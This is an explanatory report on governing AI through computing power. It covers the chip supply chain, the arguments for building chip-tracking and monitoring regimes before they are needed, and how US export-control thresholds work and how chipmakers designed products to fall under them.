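# Preparing to govern AI through computing power: export controls, legal authority, enforcement capacity and the case for and against

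## Compute, AI chips and the purposes of controlling them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. For more than a decade, developers have made AI more capable partly by using much more compute. Compute governance means using control over compute, or knowledge of who has it, to influence how people develop and use AI. Governments already practise it. Some pay for public computing centres, the European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with a great deal of compute, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

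A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes text, images or other data, until its outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which are counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model that uses all its weights on every token (a fragment of a word), a common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token. Training a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. This figure is the total amount of work, whereas chip speed is measured in operations per second. A group of chips that can perform 10^20 operations per second would finish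 the training in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, if it ran at its full rated speed throughout.

How compute divides between training and inference depends on whose computers are counted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates by the chip designer Nvidia and by Amazon's cloud business that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work is inference. Leading developers divide their compute differently. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The FLOP count of a finished model, which laws tend to use, therefore covers only a fraction of the compute its developer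 used.

An AI chip is a processor designed for this kind of arithmetic and used in data centres rather than in phones or games consoles. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI lists at about $25,000 and 700 watts. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. One Google TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the measure as an imperfect proxy because a chip's performance in use can differ from its specifications.

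Data centres house the chips along with their networking, power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster, or linked group, of 20,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 14 megawatts, but each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75 times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

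### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. Its engineers draw up a layout of billions of transistors and send it to a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, which prints the layout onto discs of silicon. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres.

In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light, layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds machines that use it, as Reuters reported in *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). A foundry also needs machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers. *Beyond Chips*, a briefing from the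 American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, names four large equipment suppliers besides ASML: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

An AI processor is of little use without very fast memory beside it. Memory makers stack layers of memory to make this high-bandwidth memory, and *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, from the market-research firm Counterpoint Research, lists only three companies that sell it. A packaging plant then joins the memory and the processor in one unit. TSMC also does this work, and Counterpoint found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

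The finished chips go mostly to a few very large buyers. According to Epoch AI, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute. They rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

| Stage | Largest firms and their shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (share of AI compute) | Nvidia 67%, Google 18%, Amazon 11% | Q4 2025 | American Action Forum |
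| Contract manufacture, all chips | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, sole maker | January 2026 | Reuters |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | Q4 2025 | Epoch AI |

The manufacturing row understates TSMC's position because it covers all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for cars and appliances. For chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, TSMC already had about 90 percent of the contract market in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues. Its share of the whole contract market was 65 percent in mid-2024 and has risen since. SK Hynix, the leader in high-bandwidth memory, fell from 64 to 50 percent of that market in a year, but it lost ground only to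 Samsung, another member of the trio, which more than doubled its share. The Chinese company CXMT has reached 10 percent of the wider market in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, but does not appear among the sellers of high-bandwidth memory.

The percentages in the design row sort chips by who designed them. A chip of American design can sit in any country, so the row doesn't show who possesses the chips, although the American Action Forum takes it as evidence that US firms control most of the world's compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

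Supply is also slow to grow. ASML's EUV machines are reportedly sold out through 2028 (Sirois, 2026, *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*), and customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). ASML can raise output only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf (heise online, *Lithography systems*). As a result, a government has few companies to supervise, and a new supplier is unlikely to emerge to serve a buyer it has cut off. But the companies are American, Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese, so no single country controls the whole chain.

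### Compute governance and the alternatives

Governments can influence AI without controlling compute. They can regulate models, for instance by requiring safety tests before release. They can also limit what data developers may train on, or regulate uses by banning a product or making its maker liable for harm. Compute governance acts on a physical input that every large model needs. Some rules regulate models but use compute to decide which ones they cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and puts extra duties on its developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this kind of rule relies on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

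Rules on products and uses are enough for most industries, so controlling the computing power behind AI as well needs a justification. Sastry and colleagues give two. First, regulators cannot hope to find every use of a trained model, because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware and anyone who has the weights can copy them, whether the developer published them or a thief took them. Second, some harms do not scale with the size or sensitivity of the use. For example, one person with a model that can design a pathogen could spread the design widely. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a large installation and happens before any copies exist. The argument is good for large general-purpose models but weak for small specialised ones, some of which could be dangerous on modest compute. Sastry and colleagues concede that other tools must deal with those.

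Export controls are the form of compute governance with the longest record. They forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, people or uses without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips.

### Four properties that make compute governable

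In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues published the standard case for governing AI through compute. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and did not all favour the same policies. They attributed four properties to compute.

Compute is *detectable* because frontier training needs thousands of chips in one place, with the power lines and cooling plant to match. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, since most large data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

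Computing power is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Two users also cannot have the same processing time at once. A published algorithm has neither feature, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict RSA, a method of encryption, in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips, and each model of chip has a rated speed, memory size and connection speed. Nobody can measure a research team's talent in that way. Counting chips is much easier than working out how many operations a particular training run used, for which the paper found no fully standardised method.

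And it comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, with one maker of EUV machines and one dominant foundry.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties. They rated data, algorithms and talent "high" on none, and trained models "high" only on concentration, because few organisations can produce the best ones. These ratings are their judgements, but the contrast between physical chips and files that anyone can copy does not depend on the exact scores.

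Controlling compute is useful only if compute affects what AI models can do. As evidence that it does, the authors cited scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its compute, size and data grow. They also cited developers' growing demand for compute. The amount used for notable models had doubled about every six months, and had grown some 350 million-fold in 13 years. The authors made this case in early 2024, and expected that better algorithms and a less concentrated industry could weaken it.

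### Three purposes

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Because enforcement can serve several ends, this section instead sorts them by what a government is trying to achieve. From least to most demanding, the purposes are to see who is building what, to decide who gets compute, and to stop a development altogether.

To see who has compute, officials need records of where the large clusters are, who owns them and who rents them. These records can be rough. Epoch AI, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, put Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. An official could conclude from this estimate that DeepMind was among the best-equipped developers in the world, but could not use it to police a limit. The range spans 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the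 estimated fleet of SpaceXAI, a rival developer with about 615,000.

Governments can influence who gets compute by providing it as well as by withholding it. The American and British governments have set up national AI computing resources partly so that academics can run experiments they could not otherwise afford. Withholding compute is harder because it requires the legal power to refuse a sale, sellers who know who their customers are, and some way of checking where the chips went afterwards. A control meant to keep a rival behind can still work if some chips are smuggled, as long as the rival ends up with far fewer than it would have bought. The American Action Forum applies this standard to US export controls when it advises policymakers to treat them as a way to slow China's progress rather than halt it.

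Stopping means that nobody, anywhere, trains a certain kind of model or goes past a certain scale, so partial control is not enough. Suppose that 1 percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or 150,000, escaped control. The loss would matter little to a policy of keeping ahead of a rival. But that many chips would exceed OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, so a ban on training models of that class would have failed. A regime for stopping must also bind companies in the government's own country and cover both chips sold years ago and chips that rival states make for themselves.

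A regime that serves one purpose well can therefore fail at another, even a less demanding one. Export licences can keep chips from a foreign rival without giving officials any information about what a domestic company is training. Ansari rated 20 technical tools for feasibility and found a similar mismatch. Cloud companies' billing records already exist and can support domestic rules if the companies cooperate. A treaty between rivals would need evidence that neither side could fake, such as logs from counters inside the chips that record every operation, but these counters are among the least developed of the 20 tools.

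## Why build the regime before it is needed

A government that decided tomorrow to slow AI development would lack most of the means to do so. Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, and the devices that might prove to a rival state what a chip is computing are still prototypes. The argument for building these means early is based on option value, the value of being able to act later even if one never does. It does not depend on AI already being dangerous enough to restrain.

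Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes this argument in detail. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The option in question is that governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. The argument has five premises:

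1. Governments may later want to restrain AI development.
2. Restraint needs tracked chips and working checks on their use.
3. Tracking and checks take years to build.
4. Some losses of control are permanent.
5. The early steps are cheap.

### Will governments want restraint?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its one request is that Washington back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by a later count from Willison, a software developer and blogger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by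 the blogger thezvi, both companies endorsed the text.

The letter calls for a way to slow AI development but leaves open whether anyone should use it. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but he signed because he thinks having no plan for one would be negligent. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed because he believes survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Both think that no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors carry on. Nate Soares of Barnett's institute complained that the letter understates the danger. The signatories made up about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a count that thezvi quotes.

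Governments have acted too. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It called the eventual extent "highly uncertain", in a passage reproduced in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

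Burnham responded on 30 November by proposing a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve science and medicine, while bad actors should not have access to it.

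The employees' request and Burnham's guardrails are good evidence that governments may want restraint, but neither mentions chips, so they do not show whether controlling compute is the way to achieve it.

### What restraint would require

Barnett assumes a strict regime, adapted from a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under it, states ban training above a compute threshold. To enforce the ban, they move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where devices check that the chips aren't used for banned training. They track new chips from the factory so that only monitored sites receive them. They also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and they let rival states verify all of these measures. People could still use existing models.

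The regime concentrates on training because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, a finished model runs on little hardware and is easy to copy. Barnett adds that a developer cannot prove to another state that it has deleted every copy. Training spreads copies across many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

How much a government needs to track chips depends on how much assurance it wants. The United States held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and it didn't need an international register of chips to do so because it knew both companies and they complied. Barnett concedes that chip monitoring matters less to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. Monitoring becomes necessary when a government has to restrain someone who wants to avoid detection, or convince a rival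 that it is restraining itself.

Designs for such a regime vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the components of eight proposals. Seven call for on-site inspectors, seven for a register of chip locations, and six for tracking chip production. Four include kill switches to disable chips. Only the proposal by Scher and colleagues would gather the chips into monitored sites, the step that Barnett's regime depends on.

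Four of the eight specify numerical limits: those by Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's classification.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Rule on cluster speed | Ways of finding hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s | Satellites, aircraft, power use, whistleblowers, interviews, researchers' employment |
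| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second | Satellites, aircraft, power use |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second | None |

The training limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the lowest is much harder to enforce. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A thousand of them running at 40 percent of that speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days but would need about 80 years to reach 10^27. According to the single analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To enforce the 10^24 limit, inspectors would therefore have to find sites a tenth of that size. A limit of 10^27 avoids much of this difficulty but permits far larger models, and governments would have to lower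 it as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for dangerous abilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits fall, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before monitoring known chips or tracking new ones does. They examined only technical feasibility and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may constrain these measures sooner.

### Chips sold before the rules

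Building a regime will probably take years, although Barnett gives no timetable. Monitoring devices must withstand attack by a state that has the chips in its own buildings, and rivals must agree to inspections. A rule that requires tracking devices in new chips also doesn't cover chips already sold, so its coverage grows only as new chips make up a larger share of the total.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it keeps tripling each year, chips sold before the rule will make up a third of the stock after one year and a ninth after two. The latest published growth rate for compute capacity is lower, at 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). At that rate, the old chips' share would fall to 38 percent after one year, 15 percent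 after two and 6 percent after three.

Each year of delay in starting a tracking rule for new chips multiplies the number of chips left outside it by 2.6. Sellers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the rule had taken effect then, those 20 million, less any scrapped, would remain outside it at the end of 2027, in a total stock of 135 million. If it took effect a year later, 52 million would remain outside. The untracked share shrinks quickly as new chips are sold, whenever the rule begins, but the number of untracked chips falls only when their owners retire them.

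These totals may be too low. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest sites held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of deployed compute, which implies a total stock of about 44 million.

The leftover chips matter most to a ban, because even a small leak can defeat it. One percent of 52 million is 520,000 H100-equivalents. If someone could assemble them in one place and run them at the same 40 percent utilization, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

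However, a government can still order the owners of chips sold before the rule to register them. Such an order could easily cover much of the stock. About 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

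That is some evidence against Barnett's worry that chips are spreading too widely to track, but only in relative terms. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If so, the compute outside those five companies still grew roughly sixfold over the same seven quarters. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search of ownership records.

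Some of the work can be done quickly. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covered 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips in the version that Koopmanschap and Barten used. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its researchers had no legal power to demand answers. A government with that power could probably compile a usable register of large sites much faster than it could develop secure monitoring devices and persuade a rival to accept them.

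### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, sorts them into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | States cannot track existing chips; states cannot track new production | None |
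| Weaker training thresholds | None | Training spreads across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer inference replace large training runs |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and copy itself without people |
| Political obstacles | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; deterrence is too weak | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | None |

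"Catastrophically dangerous" here covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly and models that could greatly help to build one that could, including by automating AI research. It also covers any model that someone could modify to do either.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements. Some are easy to accept, since nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm or recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Others are more debatable. For example, Barnett rates a refusal of international verification as reversible, citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. It is uncertain whether states would accept the same at military data centres, and a war between the United States and China could rule out talks.

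A reversible failure can still do permanent damage. In Barnett's chart of how the pathways interact, eight of the other 14 can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, defeated monitoring and refused verification, are rated reversible. A state that kept inspectors out for a year could let them in later, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

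The ratings also show a limit to what early work on hardware can achieve. All five of the near-permanent losses concern methods and models, which anyone can copy. A register of chips prevents none of these losses by itself. It helps only if governments go on to restrict training before someone builds the dangerous model, and the quality of the register has little bearing on how long they have to do so.

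Nobody knows when it will be too late to act, and Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return. Researchers cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many, or measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous development without human help. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett concludes that they should act early. That is reasonable, but the argument does not depend on warning signs, so it applies equally well in any year. A government cannot use it to judge how much to spend this year, or whether it is already too late.

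### What the early steps would cost

Barnett recommends tracking existing AI chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing mechanisms to monitor chips, tracking AI capabilities, and pursuing diplomacy, especially between the United States and China. The paper describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them.

That description is fair for several of the measures, which do not stop anyone from training a model. Governments can fund research on monitoring, protect whistleblowers, require developers to report their chips and capabilities, and exchange the locations of major data centres with China.

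Other measures under the same headings would be more burdensome. Barnett suggests that new chips should function only if they securely prove their location, and that governments should restrict small buyers' direct purchases and steer them towards renting from cloud companies. A university that wanted its own machines would lose that choice, and the largest cloud companies would gain customers. Keeping the supply chain concentrated requires export controls on chipmaking equipment, which reduce the manufacturers' sales. Governments could also station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. These measures may be worth having, but a government could not justify them by saying they impose little burden.

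### The case for waiting

Quartz reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued at the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, that governments should not rush to regulate AI before fully understanding it. A government that waits may learn that it will never need the regime, and so save the whole cost of building it.

Suppose that waiting a year would show for certain whether governments will need the regime. Let p be the probability that they will, C the cost of preparing, V the value of successful restraint, and d the drop in the chance of success from starting a year late. On average, waiting saves (1 − p) × C and loses p × d × V. If p is 10 percent and d is 5 percentage points, the saving is 0.9C and the loss is 0.005V. Waiting is then better unless successful restraint is worth more than 180 times the cost of preparing.

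The inputs are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks restraint might prevent human extinction will consider 180 a very low bar for a few registers and research grants, while someone who expects AI's harms to be ordinary and repairable may not. The calculation also makes waiting look better than it is, because a year seldom settles a question like this. Three years after Sunak's summit, the institute that Britain founded around that time still calls the extent of AI's self-improvement highly uncertain. Over those three years, the world's stock of AI compute has grown roughly thirtyfold at the rates given above.

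Early rules can also fit the wrong technology. Barnett's regime depends on a sharp distinction between training and inference, which the paper says future developments might blur. Rules can also measure the wrong thing. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule that counted only operations per second would have missed much of that change. This is a strong objection to writing a fixed threshold into a treaty now, but a weak one to keeping records of chips, which would be useful under many different rules.

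The possibility of abuse is harder to answer. Some critics of "Pacing the Frontier" see any groundwork for international control as a step towards tyranny, a view thezvi dismisses. There is a problem even if that view goes too far. Export controls target foreign buyers, but Anthropic suspended two models entirely to comply with them. A chip that works only while it can prove its location would give whoever runs the system a way to shut down other people's data centres.

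Legislators could set up record-keeping now and vote later on the power to disable chips. But the hardware is harder to postpone, because a security device is hard to add once a chip has left the factory, and each year of delay puts more chips without one into use.

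## Which chips and how much computing to control

An export ban, a chip register and a rule about tracking devices each need a test for which chips they cover. Sales staff and customs officers have to apply the test, so it has to use facts they can look up. US rules use the chip's specifications. When companies asked how the first chip controls, from October 2022, defined AI, Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, replied that the controls depend on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

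Laws about AI models set their thresholds on training compute instead.

### How US rules score a chip

The main score is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out this definition in its rule of October 2023. For three Nvidia chips the sums are:

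- A100, the leading AI chip before the H100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800
- H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule: 148 × 16 = 2,368, or about 2,370

Multiplying by bit length means a designer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. The H100 performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is the same at both precisions. If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts. The rule ignores the faster speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. The 2022 rule was much vaguer because it relied on "operations" without defining them. Companies complained that they could do the calculation in several ways, and BIS agreed.

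The second score, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023 because buyers could otherwise get round a TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. An A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but still have a density of 6.0. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the score by adding older circuitry to the chip.

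The 2023 rule combined the two scores in two levels of control.

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Sellers needed a licence to export data-centre chips at the stricter level to China and many other countries. They could ship chips at the lighter level to China if they notified BIS and officials did not object within 25 days.

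The A100 and the H100 meet both tests for the stricter level. The H20 doesn't meet the criteria in any row. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400. Its processor is as large as the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would have made it subject to controls. Nvidia must have designed the chip to stay under these limits.

Buyers could also avoid the controls by using chips that score below the floor of 1,600. Ten chips scoring 1,582 each would equal an H100, and none of them would reach any of the limits. But connecting ten times as many chips would add some expense, use more power and lose some speed, which makes this option less attractive.

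### Chips designed to pass

The October 2022 rule had a different test. According to Kendler, it covered only chips that could both perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (a TPP of 4,800) and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The second condition made some sense because training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links delay them all.

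But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. Its A800 was an A100 with the links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, the only difference between the two according to a Lenovo Press server product guide. Nvidia confirmed the chip a month after the rule came out. It was the first reported case of a US company making an advanced processor for China to fit the new rules, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Nvidia had a large incentive, since it reportedly stood to lose $400 million in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. The H800, a version of the H100 with a similar cut, followed in 2023, according to AleksandarK's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*.

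A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips it did not control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

| Chip | Link speed, GB per second | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Caught | Caught |
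| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not caught | Caught |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Caught | Caught |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Not caught | Caught |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not caught | Not caught |

Nvidia did the opposite with the H20, giving up most of the arithmetic speed but keeping fast links and very fast memory. The H20 is nearly seven times slower than an H100 for training. But it can be faster for inference, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token. If a single user runs a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, an H20 reading 4,000 gigabytes per second can produce up to about 57 tokens per second. An H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, can produce up to about 48.

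The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the model at once. One pass through the weights then yields a token for every user, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On the same figures, and ignoring the memory each conversation uses, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. So the H20 is a good inference chip but not a substitute for the H100. BIS wrote the 2023 limits to catch training chips and gave no weight to memory bandwidth, which makes the H20 good at inference.

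In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory itself, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips. Memory already packaged with a processor was covered by the rules for that processor, so it could still be exported to China in the H20 until Washington separately required a licence for that chip in April 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now lets officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

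### Why a good limit is hard to write

Any fixed limit creates a market for the best chip beneath it. The 2026 limits are also close to the specifications of existing chips. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1 percent of the limit, and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Nvidia's H200 is further below the limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

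In this case, though, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have drawn the limit around chips that were already on sale, and it added a condition that the earlier rules lacked. According to its summary of the policy, a chip qualifies only if American customers could already buy it when the rule came out, so a new chip that Nvidia designs to score 20,999 would not qualify. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment, whereas the 2023 definition used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed. These changes are improvements, but the cut-off date means officials have to issue a new rule whenever they want to admit a newer product.

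A fixed limit also falls further behind leading American chips as they improve. In October 2022 a TPP of 4,800 was 30 percent of the H100's score. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, scores about 36,000, so the same limit is now 13 percent of a leading chip's score. This suits a government that wants the widest possible lead, which was the aim Kendler described, because the control tightens without a rule change. But ordinary products also gradually exceed the limit. Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,285, and the company released a slower version for Chinese customers.

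BIS foresaw the problem with consumer goods, so the 2023 rule exempts chips with a performance score below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and lets sellers export faster ones after giving notice. The exemption protects gamers but weakens the test, because it depends partly on how a company advertises a chip, and a buyer can put gaming cards in a server. BIS asked the public for better ways to separate harmless chips from those that could train large models.

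Broad wording can leave companies unsure what a rule covers. The 2022 rule also covered any other listed item that met or exceeded the chip limits. One company asked whether this included parts for network routers, because the text could be read as covering almost any data processing. Another warned that firms unsure of the rules would refuse legitimate sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the catch-all with additions to nine named categories and said it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment. It refused a request to exempt computers that contain a single controlled chip, because an exporter could then evade the rule by putting chips into computers before shipping them.

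Officials can act faster by writing to tell a company that certain products need a licence. Nvidia and AMD disclosed such requirements for their A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X chips several weeks before the 2022 rule. A letter can cover a specific chip immediately, and it is harder to evade than a published formula, which chipmakers can design around. But other sellers can't read it, as they could a published rule. Computer makers who had received no letter asked BIS what rules applied to them, and Kendler would not comment on whether anyone had received one.

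Some companies wanted months of notice before new limits took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. Controls based on numerical limits therefore need engineers who can spot new workarounds quickly and a procedure for changing those limits without long notice.

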